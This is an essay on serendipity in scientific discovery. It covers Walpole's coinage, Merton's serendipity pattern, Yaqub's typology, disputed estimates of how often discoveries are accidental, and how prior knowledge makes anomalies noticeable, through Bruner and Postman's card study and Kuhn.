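# Serendipity in science and the prepared observer: who notices the unexpected, and what this means for finding unexpected AI behavior

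## What serendipity means in the study of science

Serendipity is the discovery of something valuable that nobody was looking for, by someone able to see its worth. Penicillin and X-rays are the standard examples. *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) describes it as a combination of accident and sagacity, and cites estimates that it accounts for about 8 to 33 percent of scientific discoveries. Sociologists, philosophers and economists of science study it, partly because a funder who pays only for planned results may miss the unplanned ones. People who test AI models have a related problem, because a test usually checks for behavior that somebody has already thought of.

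### Walpole's word

Horace Walpole, an English antiquarian, coined the word "serendipity" in a letter to the diplomat Horace Mann on January 28, 1754. Mann had sent him a portrait of Bianca Capello, who had married a Medici Grand Duke of Tuscany. Walpole then happened upon a Capello coat of arms in an old book of Venetian arms, and it included a fleur-de-lis on a blue ball. The Medici bore the same badge, so he concluded that the Grand Duke had given it to her family to mark the marriage. In the letter, excerpted in The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016), Walpole called his find "almost of that kind which I call Serendipity". He took the word from a "silly fairy tale" about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept finding, "by accidents and sagacity", things they had not been looking for.

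Walpole remembered the animal in the tale as a mule, but *The Structure of Serendipity* (de Rond and Thietart, 2005) retells a version in which it is a camel. The princes meet a driver who has lost the camel. Though they have never seen it, they tell him that it is lame, blind in one eye and missing a tooth, and that it carries butter on one side and honey on the other. He accuses them of theft. At the emperor's court, they explain how they knew. The camel had eaten grass only on the left side of the road, and had left scattered bits of chewed grass and the prints of a dragging foot. Ants had gathered on one side of the road for the butter, and flies on the other for the honey.

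The princes' discovery depended more on sagacity than on accident. They happened to walk down a road that a camel had used, but anyone else on that road could have seen the same grass. Sagacity also mattered more in Walpole's other example, in which Lord Shaftesbury, dining at Lord Clarendon's house, noticed how respectfully Clarendon's wife treated their daughter at table and worked out that the daughter had married the Duke of York.

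Walpole added the condition that "no discovery of a thing you are looking for comes under this description". His own find was a doubtful case, because he credited it to a talisman that he said found him everything he wanted. In *Making Science by Serendipity*, the sociologist Riccardo Campa (2008) says he thinks Walpole never gave an unequivocal example. He also traces how later users separated the two parts of the word's meaning, cleverness and luck. Edward Solly, the first after Walpole to use the word in print, defined it in 1875 as "a particular kind of natural cleverness", while a 1952 dictionary defined it as sheer luck.

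De Rond and Thietart emphasize cleverness over chance. They treat serendipity as a capability, the ability to spot "matching pairs" of events that belong together in some useful way. They argue that researchers can study a capability but can do little more with pure chance than assign it a probability. That is a fair reason for studying the observer, but the observer also needs something to notice, as the princes needed what they came across on the road. Copeland (2019), in *On Serendipity in Science*, finds accounts built on one person's insight too narrow for another reason, which is that a discovery also depends on timing, resources and the people around the observer.

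### Merton's serendipity pattern

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences. He had come across it by chance in the Oxford English Dictionary in the 1930s. In 1948 he described what he called the "serendipity pattern" in research, in which someone observes an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum that prompts a new theory or the extension of an old one.

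Merton called a finding "unanticipated" when research meant to test one hypothesis yields a by-product that bears on theories not in question when the work began. Charles Richet, a French physiologist, was looking for the threshold doses of various poisons when he found that he could sensitize a body to a toxic substance, a discovery that contributed to the understanding of allergies.

An observation is anomalous if it conflicts with prevailing theory or established facts. The pathologist Robin Warren saw bacteria in biopsies from human stomachs at a time when specialists believed that bacteria could not survive there. Someone who had never heard that the stomach was sterile would have had no reason to be surprised. Whether something is an anomaly therefore depends on what the observer already knows, which is one reading of Louis Pasteur's remark that chance favors the prepared mind.

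"Strategic" is the least obvious of the three. It means that the fact must have implications for general theory, which Merton said depends on "what the observer brings to the datum". In 1820 Hans Christian Oersted noticed that a compass needle moved whenever he switched on the current in a nearby wire. This small movement became strategic because it connected electricity to magnetism. Even then, other scientists received it as an interesting new phenomenon, and about a decade passed before Michael Faraday identified electromagnetic induction.

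This last condition makes Merton's pattern narrower than the ordinary meaning of serendipity. A chemist discovered saccharin after noticing a sweet taste on his hands. The discovery was valuable and unsought, but it led to no new theory.

Merton connected the pattern with what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, and Campa spells out the reasoning. An observer meets a surprising fact F that existing theories cannot explain, then thinks of a hypothesis T such that, if T were true, F would be expected. So there is reason to suspect that T is true. With Warren's biopsies, F is the presence of bacteria next to damaged stomach cells, and T is the idea that the bacteria do the damage. The inference gives only a reason to investigate T, because the bacteria might just as well have moved into tissue that was already diseased. Merton therefore treated such a hypothesis as a conjecture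 that other scientists must still test.

Merton and the historian Elinor Barber finished *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity* in 1958. The book traces the word's spread from collectors and literary scholars to scientists and science writers, and Heinze (2005) describes it as both a history of the word and a sociological analysis of the meanings it acquired. The manuscript stayed in Merton's files for more than four decades. Merton explained the delay by saying he had meant it as a prologue to another book. The historian of science Steven Shapin, who reviewed the published book in American Scientist (2004), was not wholly convinced and suspected that American sociology had by then turned away from this kind of work. An Italian publisher eventually noticed a footnote that mentioned the manuscript, and the Italian translation came out in 2002. The English original followed in 2004, a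 year after Merton's death.

The word "serendipity" became common before Merton and Barber's book was published. They found only 135 uses of it in print before 1958, but in the 1990s newspapers alone used it about 13,000 times. Ross and colleagues say the book arguably founded the present field of research on serendipity. Merton also left decades of notes, clippings and letters on the subject, which proved useful too.

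### Yaqub's types and mechanisms

So many people were using the word that it was no longer clear they all meant the same thing. To find out, Yaqub, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive for *Serendipity* (2018). Yaqub picked 38 of the archive's 513 boxes as promising, took detailed notes on 22 of them and built a database of 118 examples. Each entry recorded who made the discovery, what it was and, in about 60 words, how it came about.

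Yaqub required only that an example be plausible. Merton had written reminders in the margins to check whether the anecdotes were authentic, but he mostly never managed to. The database is therefore a good guide to what people call serendipity, but rather poor evidence of how any particular discovery happened.

The two questions that sorted the stories best were whether the researcher was searching with a defined problem in mind and which problem the discovery solved. The answers give four types. Eight examples dropped out at this stage because they were remarkable only in that several people had made the same discovery independently at the same time.

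| | The find solves a problem people already had in view | The find solves a different problem, or one that comes up later |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted search** | *Mertonian*: the problem in hand, by an unexpected route (Goodyear, vulcanized rubber) | *Walpolian*: a different problem (Buchner, cell-free fermentation) |
| **Untargeted search** | *Bushian*: an existing problem (Fahlberg, saccharin) | *Stephanian*: a problem nobody had yet posed (Benedictus, safety glass) |

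In 1897 Eduard Buchner was looking for a way to extract proteins from bacteria for immunization when he found that a cell-free yeast extract still turned sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. This showed that fermentation did not require whole cells, and the study of enzymes grew out of that result. The discovery fits Walpole's rule because Buchner made it while looking for something else.

Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulfur touch a hot stove. The result was vulcanized rubber, which he had wanted but reached by a route he had not planned. Yaqub names this type of serendipity after Merton because Merton, in his private notes, called Walpole's exclusion of sought discoveries "too restrictive". The label is a little unfortunate, since Merton's published account of the unanticipated datum, a by-product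 that bears on some other theory, fits Buchner much better than Goodyear. *Modelling serendipity in a computational context* (2014) recounts that the chemist Royston Roberts used the name "pseudoserendipity" for cases like Goodyear's, in which an accident leads to the discovery somebody was after. On a strict definition Roberts is right to separate these cases from serendipity, since only Goodyear's method was unsought.

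Constantin Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879, with no specific goal, when his sandwich tasted oddly sweet. He went back to the laboratory and tasted everything on his worktable until he found the source, a beaker that had boiled over. He had made the sweet compound before by another method, but had no reason to taste it then. Yaqub calls this type of serendipity Bushian, after Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator who argued in 1945 that useful discoveries often come from remote and unexpected sources.

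In 1903 the French chemist Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that it kept its shape although the glass had broken. A solution of cellulose nitrate had evaporated inside and left a film that the fragments stuck to. He learned only afterwards of people injured by flying glass in car accidents. Yaqub names this type of serendipity after the economist Paula Stephan, who wrote of "finding answers to questions not yet posed".

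These boundaries are soft, as Yaqub admits. Fahlberg's research looks untargeted until one learns that a sugar import company had set up the program. Goodyear's case changes type depending on the period one considers. At the stove, he let some rubber and sulfur touch a hot surface with no apparent search underway, and the result solved an existing problem, so that moment alone is Bushian serendipity. The case becomes Mertonian if one includes the previous ten years, because he had been working on this problem all along. The longer period is more useful for understanding the observer, because ten years of failures largely explain why Goodyear knew what he was looking at.

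Extending the window forward can have the same effect. Roy Plunkett was searching for a non-toxic refrigerant when he found Teflon, at first too expensive to be of any use. Yaqub classes it as Stephanian at that point, and as Walpolian once the developers of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that could resist a corrosive gas. (Since Plunkett did have a target, the table's own terms would seem to rule out Stephanian from the start.)

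Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not automatically support untargeted research, because we would first have to know how often each type of serendipity in the typology occurs, and we cannot learn that from a set of unverified anecdotes. Bush, and others since, used unexpected discoveries to argue against tying research to specific goals, but Buchner and Goodyear both had specific goals.

Besides the types, Yaqub looked for the ways in which serendipity comes about, and found four recurring mechanisms:

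- *Theory-led*: a result stands out because theory or experience led people to expect something else. The discoverers of uranium fission had asked whether irradiating uranium produces radium, and what they actually found was more important than a yes would have been.
- *Observer-led*: one person sees what others miss, thanks to skill, routine or instruments. Some 500 people attended the 1912 lecture at which William Ramsay made his newly discovered gases glow. Only Georges Claude saw a commercial light in it.
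- *Error-borne*: a spill, a lapse or a contaminated sample produces the effect. Fumes from a spilled jar of mercury brought out the image on a photographic plate that Louis Daguerre had put away in a cabinet overnight.
- *Network-emergent*: the discovery needs several people. Peter Agre kept finding an unwanted protein in his tests for a blood-group antigen, until a professor of haematology he visited suggested that it was a channel through the cell membrane.

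A discovery belongs to one type only, but mechanisms combine. Yaqub thinks each of them is to some degree necessary and none is likely to be enough alone. (The terms are not stable in the literature: *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity* (2022) lists the four mechanisms as "types".)

Yaqub found no detectable link between the type of serendipity and the mechanism behind it, such as errors mattering more in untargeted work. A chi-squared test, which compares the number of cases in each pairing with the number expected if type and mechanism were unrelated, gave a statistic of 10.82 and a p-value of 0.28. Unrelated categories would therefore produce a mismatch at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The test was weak, however, because it spread roughly 110 unverified stories over sixteen pairings and took no account of mechanisms acting together.

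### From accident to explanation

To understand who notices the unexpected, it is more useful to divide serendipity into steps than into types. Ross and colleagues divide Jocelyn Bell's discovery of pulsars, which began with an odd trace from a radio telescope, into three parts: the accidental observation, the recognition that it was notable, and a person with the expertise and contacts to make the most of it. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) likewise separates exposure to the unexpected from the ability to see its scientific value. A slightly finer division gives five steps, all of which occurred in Warren's discovery of stomach bacteria: exposure, noticing, judging the thing important, follow-up and explanation.

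Exposure means that someone is in a position to observe the unexpected thing. Warren, doing routine work, happened to examine his specimens at a magnification high enough to show bacteria. People disagree about how much luck this step involves. According to *Predictable serendipity* (2026), new tools commonly trigger the discoveries that people call serendipitous, several researchers could make the same discovery with the same tool, and science can therefore plan for surprise by building tools. That may well be true of exposure, but it does not explain which of the people using the tool will notice anything odd.

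Warren noticed the bacteria and saw that the stomach cells near them were damaged. He thought the observation was important, but the specialists disagreed, and he had trouble interesting them in it. A young doctor, Barry Marshall, joined him for the follow-up, the work of checking and reproducing an anomaly once someone has noticed it. Marshall tried for months to grow the bacteria in culture. The laboratory assumed they would grow within two days, so it threw away any plates with no visible growth after 48 hours. Then Marshall left for the Easter weekend, the plates stayed in the incubator for five days, and he came back to find a culture growing. The explanation that bacteria cause stomach ulcers met so much resistance from gastroenterologists that Marshall resorted to experimenting on himself. He and Warren later received a Nobel Prize.

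An accident helped at the fourth step as well as the first, so luck wasn't confined to the start. Copeland goes further and objects to dividing discoveries into lucky and planned parts at all. In her example, John Cade unexpectedly found that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, then tested it on patients with mania, expecting it to work. Some historians count the guinea pig finding as a serendipitous discovery and the trial as a separate, planned one. Copeland replies that the guinea pigs' lethargy was not a discovery in psychiatry until the trial succeeded. People can apply the label "serendipitous" only once they know the outcome.

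She is right about the label, so nobody at the second step can know whether an observation will turn out to be serendipitous. The steps are still useful for locating failures. A master's student named Scott reported that a secretion from the pancreas controls sugar metabolism, but his supervisor dismissed the observation and edited the article before publication. Scott had noticed the effect, so the failure was in judging its importance. Years later the supervisor wrote to Scott and accepted much of the blame.

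Several people can share the steps of a serendipitous discovery. When Mering and Minkowski were studying animals without a pancreas, their technician noticed flies gathering around the urine, which proved to be full of sugar. Projects also divide the work, in different ways. Citizen science is research in which unpaid members of the public collect, classify or analyze data. A professional pipeline is a fixed sequence of paid or automated steps that processes data or tests a system against set goals. One project can combine the two. *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity* points out that citizen science already uses machine learning to get through large amounts of data.

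## How often discoveries are accidental, and how good the evidence is

The range of 8 to 33 percent that Ross and colleagues cite comes from three studies, none of which sampled scientific discoveries in general. One counted remarks by scientists who had written famous papers, another surveyed researchers, and the third counted drugs. Newer studies have counted other things, and their results range from zero to 70 percent.

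### The estimates

The 8 percent figure comes from Campanario (1996), which examined 205 commentaries from Citation Classics, a feature in which researchers looked back on their own heavily cited work. McCay-Peet and Wells (2017) report that 17 of the commentaries, or 8.3 percent, mentioned chance or luck in the research, and that only one or two percent used the word "serendipity". Luck may also have played a part in research whose commentary didn't mention it.

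*Tales of the Unexpected*, a 2022 working paper by Herbert, Plume and colleagues from the publisher Elsevier, gives a figure of 17 percent from a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers. Ross and colleagues quote the figure without the question the researchers answered. The wording matters because "Have you ever made an unexpected discovery?" and "Did chance lead to your last paper?" would get very different answers.

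The highest of the three figures differs slightly from its source. Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, give it as 35.2 percent, and it covers only anticancer drugs in clinical use. They took their stories from one scientific paper and three books, one of them called *Happy Accidents*, and kept a story only if it included both a chance event and somebody who saw its potential. They then added each drug's chemical derivatives (drugs of similar structure that treat the same condition), which make up more than half of the total.

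| | Drugs in use | Accident in the drug's own discovery | Derivatives of those drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anticancer drugs** | 88 | 13 (14.8%) | 18 (20.5%) | 31 (35.2%) |
| **All small-molecule drugs** | 1,437 | 84 (5.8%) | 263 (18.3%) | 347 (24.1%) |

Penicillin alone adds 21 derivatives to the count. These owe something to the original accident, but chemists who modify penicillin know what they are looking for. One blood thinner appears twice, once as dicoumarol and once, spelled "dicumarol", as a derivative of warfarin.

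Accidents seem to have played a smaller part in the discovery of newer antidepressants. In *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues (2025) examined original articles, company documents and interviews for 20 of these drugs. They judged separately whether the discovery of each drug's first notable property was accidental and whether the discovery of the next one was. They found no accident at either step for 18 drugs, and one accident each for the other two, moclobemide and ketamine. Moclobemide came out of a search for drugs to lower blood lipids. It didn't lower them, but in rats it unexpectedly inhibited an enzyme that some older antidepressants also inhibit, and its makers then deliberately tested it on depression. Ketamine was first used as an anesthetic, and its effect on depression was noticed in people taking it illicitly.

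The same group had earlier found that serendipity contributed to most of the psychiatric drugs of the 1950s, so part of the difference is probably a real change in how companies look for drugs. Counting by drug distorts this result too, but in favor of planning. For example, desvenlafaxine is the main active substance the body makes from venlafaxine, but the two count as separate planned discoveries.

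The largest recent measurement, *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024), compared grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with the publications that resulted. The NIH assigns its grants to categories by disease and research area. Aslan and colleagues trained a text classifier on these grants, then used it to categorize the publications in 1.25 million grant-publication pairs. In 70 percent of pairs, the publication had at least one category that the grant lacked. This fell to 58 percent when they merged similar categories, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". Only 13 percent of publications had no category in common with their grant. *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* (2024) similarly found that most of 337,573 pairs, covering four diseases, crossed from one disease to another.

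A new category is weak evidence of serendipity, because these studies counted it whether or not anyone was surprised. A cancer researcher may have planned from the start to publish on diabetes but left it out of the proposal. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that what looks unexpected in the text may not have surprised the investigators.

### Why the figures disagree

Campanario's figure and the survey's both depend on what scientists say about themselves, and scientists have reason to understate luck, since admitting to it can suggest that anybody could have made the discovery. Yaqub mentions the dispute over the antibiotic streptomycin, in which Selman Waksman and his student both claimed credit but only Waksman acknowledged any serendipity. Other scientists say they had a hunch before the accident, a claim nobody can verify afterwards.

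It is also hard to say what counts as one discovery. Yaqub follows a chain that starts with a fever remedy from a Peruvian tree. The remedy led chemists to quinine, and William Perkin discovered a synthetic dye by accident while trying to make quinine artificially. Dyes led to the idea of chemicals that selectively kill bacteria, which motivated the search for antibiotics, and the chain ends with mass-produced penicillin. Yaqub counts eight instances of serendipity along the way, "perhaps more". Someone tallying medicines could count the chain as one accident, as eight, or as dozens if they included the derivatives.

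The definition of serendipity can change a figure just as much. A participant in a trial of the antihistamine Dramamine noticed that it helped with travel sickness. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues classify this and the other 52 discoveries made in the clinic as pseudoserendipity, Roberts's name for an accident that leads to something already sought. That is an odd reading, since the trial was not looking for a travel sickness remedy, and Yaqub counts Dramamine as serendipity. But if we accept their reading and use a strict definition that excludes pseudoserendipity, we must drop 53 of the 84 drugs, which leaves at most 31, or about 2 percent of the drugs on the market.

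A loose definition has the opposite problem. Ross and colleagues warn of "conceptual bloat" if every accident counts as the possible origin of a serendipitous discovery. Almost any discovery involves a moment of surprise, so the share counted as serendipitous would approach 100 percent, and the word would no longer distinguish one discovery from another. Busch (2022), in *Towards a theory of serendipity*, proposes three necessary conditions: agency, surprise and value. Agency separates serendipity from plain luck, and surprise separates it from planned innovation. As Copeland pointed out, the value condition means that nobody can call an event serendipitous until its outcome is known.

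### The missing denominator

Ross and colleagues describe a publication bias in which people tell serendipity stories only when they end well. A chemist who spends a month on a strange reading and traces it to a leaking valve has nothing to publish. So nobody knows how many anomalies scientists have pursued without result, let alone how many they noticed and ignored.

Suppose a historian collects ten discoveries that each began with an anomaly. If scientists in that field pursued 20 anomalies in all, half of them led to a discovery. If they pursued 20,000, one in 2,000 did. The historian's list would be the same in both cases, but a young researcher should get different advice in each. At two weeks of work per anomaly, a discovery would take four weeks on average in the first case and about 77 years in the second.

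The percentages for papers and drugs have the same limitation. Campanario's 8.3 percent is the share of celebrated papers whose authors mentioned luck, whereas a researcher with an odd result wants to know what share of odd results lead to anything. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(discovery | anomaly) = P(anomaly | discovery) × P(discovery) / P(anomaly)

Here P(discovery | anomaly) is the probability of a discovery given an anomaly. Collections of success stories can be used to make, at best, a rough estimate of P(anomaly | discovery), but not to estimate the other two terms on the right.

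This also weakens the stories as evidence about observers. Even if all ten discoverers had long experience in their field, we couldn't count that as support for Pasteur's prepared mind without knowing how many equally experienced people saw the same thing and ignored it. For neon lighting, we know roughly how many people had the same opportunity, the 500 or so at Ramsay's lecture, but we don't know what the others in the audience knew, or whether any of them had Claude's idea and didn't pursue it.

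Published accounts of successful discoveries often leave out some of what happened. The biologist Peter Medawar asked whether the scientific paper is a fraud, and the physicist Richard Feynman used his Nobel lecture to describe a sequence of events and ideas that he said he could not describe in regular journals. Most of the original papers in Campanario's study did not reveal the accident, and only five explained it or gave enough hints to work out what had happened.

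Retelling can also make a discovery sound more accidental than it was. Merton acknowledged that many of his unverified anecdotes were understated, exaggerated or legends. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues argue that their figures are probably too low because researchers leave accidents out of their reports. That is plausible, but their sources were popular and historical accounts of drug discovery, whose writers are more likely to embellish a good story about an accident than to leave it out.

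### What better evidence would look like

*Serendipity and the History of the Philosophy of Science* observes that many accounts of discovery take the accident for granted and start with what came after it. Better evidence has to be collected before anyone knows the outcome. One way is to watch scientists at work, as the psychologist Kevin Dunbar did, and record every unexpected result as it occurs and whether the scientists pursue it or explain it away. This gives a count of all the unexpected results, including those that lead nowhere, but only for a few laboratories. Major discoveries are also so rare that the observer may never see one.

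In a controlled experiment, the researcher plants something odd in a task and counts how many people report it. The researcher knows exactly how many people were exposed, and random assignment can show whether an instruction made them more or less likely to notice. These experiments are good for studying whether people notice something, but much less useful for studying whether they follow it up, because they usually last minutes or hours. Follow-up can take far longer, and Marshall spent months trying to grow his bacteria.

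A matched comparison of people who saw the same anomaly is more useful for studying why some followed it up and others did not. In 1958, the sociologists Bernard Barber and Renée Fox published one about two scientists who had independently noticed that an injection made rabbits' ears flop. Two people are too few to estimate how often scientists follow up on anomalies, but the comparison includes someone who missed the discovery, which collections of success stories almost never do.

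Funding records are promising because they list projects before the results exist, though they would be more useful if they tracked failures. Aslan and colleagues excluded grants that had produced no publications, because there was nothing to classify, so their study also leaves out failed projects.

### The argument for untargeted research

The missing denominator matters most in arguments about research funding. In 1946, a year after Bush's report, the first director of the NIH grants program argued against targeting, saying that the "bypaths" of research often lead to more important findings than the main roads. NIH director Harold Varmus made a similar argument in 1997, when critics in Congress and elsewhere complained that the agency's spending did not match the burden of different diseases.

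Sampat and Yaqub respond that serendipity is "a hypothesis, not a fact". It would be a reason to favor untargeted research only if a dollar spent without a target produced more valuable surprises than a dollar spent with one.

Yaqub replies that targeted research produces serendipity too, as it did for Buchner and Goodyear. Pasteur's work for the French wine industry helped establish bacteriology, and efforts at Bell Labs to remove static hiss from telephones helped create radio astronomy. Yaqub adds that if serendipity is just as prevalent in targeted research, the case for basic science seems weaker. These examples show that targeted research can produce surprises, but not which kind of research produces more of them, because Yaqub's reply also lacks a count of all the projects of each kind.

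Aslan and colleagues come closest to supplying one. NIH awards some grants through requests for applications, which set aside money for a narrowly defined area. Publications from these grants were about 4 percentage points *more* likely than others to have an unexpected category, and still about 3 points more likely after adjusting for the type of grant. Disease-oriented grants, however, had a share of unexpected categories about 3 points lower. Clinical grants were slightly more likely to yield at least one unexpected category, but the share of such categories in their publications was slightly lower.

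These differences are small and point in both directions, so they give little support to the belief that untargeted research is much better at producing surprises. They also do not establish that targeting is better, because the results are only descriptive and some of the "targeted" money may have gone to unusually adventurous projects. NIH managers sometimes use requests for applications to fund potential breakthroughs that score poorly in ordinary peer review.

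Frequency may be the wrong thing to compare because, as Yaqub points out, a few serendipitous discoveries can matter more than many others. Untargeted research could deserve its funding if its surprises were rare but very important. Aslan and colleagues found almost the same rates of unexpectedness among the most cited 10, 5 and 1 percent of publications as among all publications. This is only weak evidence against that possibility, since citations may not capture a finding whose main use comes decades later.

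Serendipity is a better argument for public funding than for untargeted funding. A company has less reason to pay for research, whether or not it has a target, because the company may be unable to use a surprising result that another company could exploit.

Coburn suggests a more direct test in *Why researchers change direction*. She interviewed 21 biomedical researchers, almost all of whom stressed the role of serendipity, and proposes that funders compare traditional grants with flexible ones that let researchers follow the work wherever it leads. If funders assigned the grants at random and recorded dead ends as well as discoveries, they could calculate how often each kind of grant leads to a valuable surprise.

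## How prior knowledge makes an observation surprising

Louis Pasteur made his remark about chance and the prepared mind on December 7, 1854, in a speech at the opening of the science faculty at Lille, where he was the new dean. He was arguing that an industrial region had good reason to teach theory. His example was the electric telegraph, which he traced back to Oersted's moving compass needle. The audience might attribute Oersted's discovery to chance, Pasteur said, but in the fields of observation chance favors only prepared minds. The popular English version, which Ross and colleagues quote as "chance favours the prepared mind", drops the word "only". Pasteur was claiming that preparation is necessary, not that it is sufficient.

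Oersted was prepared in two ways. Like any physicist, he knew where a compass needle should point. He had also believed for years in a link between electricity and magnetism, and had suggested in print that someone look for it. By his own later account, he meant to try a wire near a needle before a lecture, ran out of time and did it in front of the audience instead, so the discovery was less accidental than Pasteur implied. The needle moved only weakly, and Oersted recalled that the experiment made no strong impression on the audience.

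The needle, like the bacteria in Warren's biopsies, could surprise only someone who had expected something else.

### Surprise as a number

Information theory has a simple measure of surprise. For an observation x, it is

S(x) = −log₂ P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the observer gave x beforehand. The unit is the bit. An event the observer was certain of has a surprise of zero, a fair coin landing heads has one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event has about ten. P(x) depends on the observer, so two people can watch the same event and get different values.

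Suppose a pen recorder can draw 16 different shapes. A novice doesn't know which are common, so he gives each a probability of 1 in 16. An expert knows that two of the shapes make up nearly everything the pen draws. She gives those two 49 percent each and divides the remaining 2 percent equally among the other 14, or 1 in 700 each. The pen then draws one of the 14.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
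| Surprise at a common shape | 4.0 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Surprise at the rare shape | 4.0 bits | 9.5 bits |
| Average surprise the observer expects | 4.0 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Rare shape, compared with that average | 0 | +8.3 bits |

The last row matters most. An observation stands out when it is much more surprising than what the observer usually sees. For the novice, every shape is equally surprising, so none stands out. A high value of S is not enough to draw attention. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a surprise of about 226 bits, but nobody remarks on it.

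The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, described how a student and a physicist see the same photograph from a bubble chamber, a device that makes the paths of subatomic particles visible. The student sees confused and broken lines, while the physicist sees a record of familiar events. Only the physicist can therefore tell when a line should not be there.

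### When the observer rules out the true explanation

Surprise makes an observer stop and look, but what she concludes depends on which explanations she is willing to consider. Suppose the expert has excluded every familiar source of the rare shape. She now thinks there is a 99 percent chance that the equipment is faulty and a 1 percent chance that the signal comes from something new. Then a second, separate instrument records the same shape. If the first instrument was faulty, the chance of this was perhaps 1 in 1,000, whereas a new source would make it practically certain. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how well that explanation predicted the result:

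- fault: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099
- new source: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

The new source is now about ten times as likely as the fault, and its probability has gone from 1 percent to 91 percent.

A colleague who gave the new source zero probability would be just as surprised by the shape. But no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so he must conclude that both instruments are faulty, and a third would not change his mind. He can avoid this, without having thought of the right explanation in advance, by keeping a little probability for "something I haven't thought of". However, it is hard to say how well so vague an explanation predicts any particular result.

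Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann came close to the colleague's position when they discovered uranium fission. They had expected radium, but one product of the irradiated uranium behaved like barium, which is only a little over half as heavy as uranium. Kuhn quotes their 1939 report in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*. They wrote that as chemists they ought to replace radium with barium in their account of the reaction, but that as nuclear chemists with close ties to physics they could not bring themselves to contradict all previous experience. They added that "a series of strange accidents" might have deceived them. They still published the chemistry, so they gave barium a small but nonzero probability.

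Experiments suggest that people can miss a true explanation just because they have a reason to dismiss the evidence for it. Baker (1994), in *How Scientists Reason*, describes an experiment by Gorman, who asked people to discover a hidden rule from feedback on their guesses and warned some of them that the feedback might contain errors, although it never did. Among people told to try to disprove their own hypotheses, those who were warned were less likely to find the rule, partly because they dismissed contrary results as errors and partly because they spent time rechecking.

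Baker also describes a study in which Chinn and Brewer gave some people a lot of evidence that a meteor impact killed the dinosaurs. When these people later read evidence against the theory, they were less willing than others to abandon it. This may have been reasonable, since a person with more evidence for a theory should need more evidence to give it up.

### Red spades and black hearts

The examples so far concern how people interpret an odd observation, but expectations can also affect what they report seeing. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed 28 Harvard and Radcliffe students five playing cards each on a tachistoscope, a device that displays pictures very briefly. Between one and four of the five cards had the wrong color for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then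 three times for 30, and so on up to one second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row. After every exposure, students reported everything they saw or thought they saw.

Participants recognized normal cards at 28 milliseconds on average and altered cards at 114. They had recognized every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still failed to recognize about one in ten of the altered cards at a full second.

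All but one of the 28 students mistook an altered card for an ordinary one at least once before getting it right. They reported a red six of spades, for instance, as a six of spades or a six of hearts, often with considerable assurance. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in succession. Half of the students gave red spades and clubs a compromise color, describing them as purple, brown or black in red light. Sixteen became confused at some point, including one who was no longer sure what a spade looked like. All of them were looking straight at the card, so this differs from inattentional blindness, in which people miss something visible because they are attending to something else.

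Six students noticed that something was wrong with a card before they knew what it was. They mistook black hearts for spades, or red spades for hearts, and complained that the symbols were the wrong way round. In the top half of a playing card, hearts point down and spades point up, so a black heart mistaken for a spade looks upside down. Four of the six went on to recognize the card. Few people could say from memory which way the symbols point, but these students must have learned it at some level to make that complaint.

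Seeing one altered card made the next one easier to recognize. Students needed 360 milliseconds to recognize an altered card if it was the first card of any kind they saw, and 420 if they had already seen normal cards, a difference that could be due to chance. After one altered card they needed 230, and after two or three they needed 84. (Most of these figures are far above the overall average of 114, so Bruner and Postman probably calculated the two sets differently.) Practice with the device is unlikely to be the main reason, because practice on normal cards did not help, but the design could not fully separate practice from expectation. In the formula, a student who has seen one red spade assigns a higher probability to seeing another.

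Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving the unexpected. But in 10 milliseconds a student may see the shape of a spade and not its color, and "black" is a sensible guess because every spade the student has seen before was black. Horner and Tung (2011) re-examined the experiment in *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn*. The entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* in FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists the outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings do not fit an interpretation of "resistance to incongruities". The idea of resistance is therefore the least secure part of the original study.

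### Kuhn on anomaly

The 2011 title mentions Kuhn because he made the experiment famous. He argued that scientific discovery follows the same course. Scientists at first see only what they expect, even in conditions where they will later see an anomaly. Then they notice that something is wrong and adjust their concepts until they expect the anomaly. Kuhn left open whether the cards were a metaphor for this or evidence of how the mind works. It is safer to read them as a metaphor, because the students already had the words "red" and "spade" and only had to put them together, whereas Hahn and Strassmann had no concept of a nucleus splitting in two.

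Kuhn argued that the knowledge that hides an anomaly at first is later the only thing that can reveal it, because novelty usually emerges for someone who knows "with precision" what to expect. In the card experiment, knowing what ordinary cards look like led people to mistake a red spade for a black one. Someone who had never seen a pack of cards would have no reason to make that mistake, but would also have no reason to think a red spade worth mentioning. Kuhn concluded that the more precise and far-reaching a theory is, the more sensitive it is as an indicator of anomaly.

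Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 after he noticed that a chemically coated screen glowed while he was running a cathode-ray tube. The screen was some distance away and the tube was shielded, so the screen should have stayed dark. At least one other investigator had seen such a glow without discovering X-rays. Röntgen studied the glow for seven weeks and found that whatever caused it traveled in straight lines from the tube, cast shadows and did not bend in a magnetic field.

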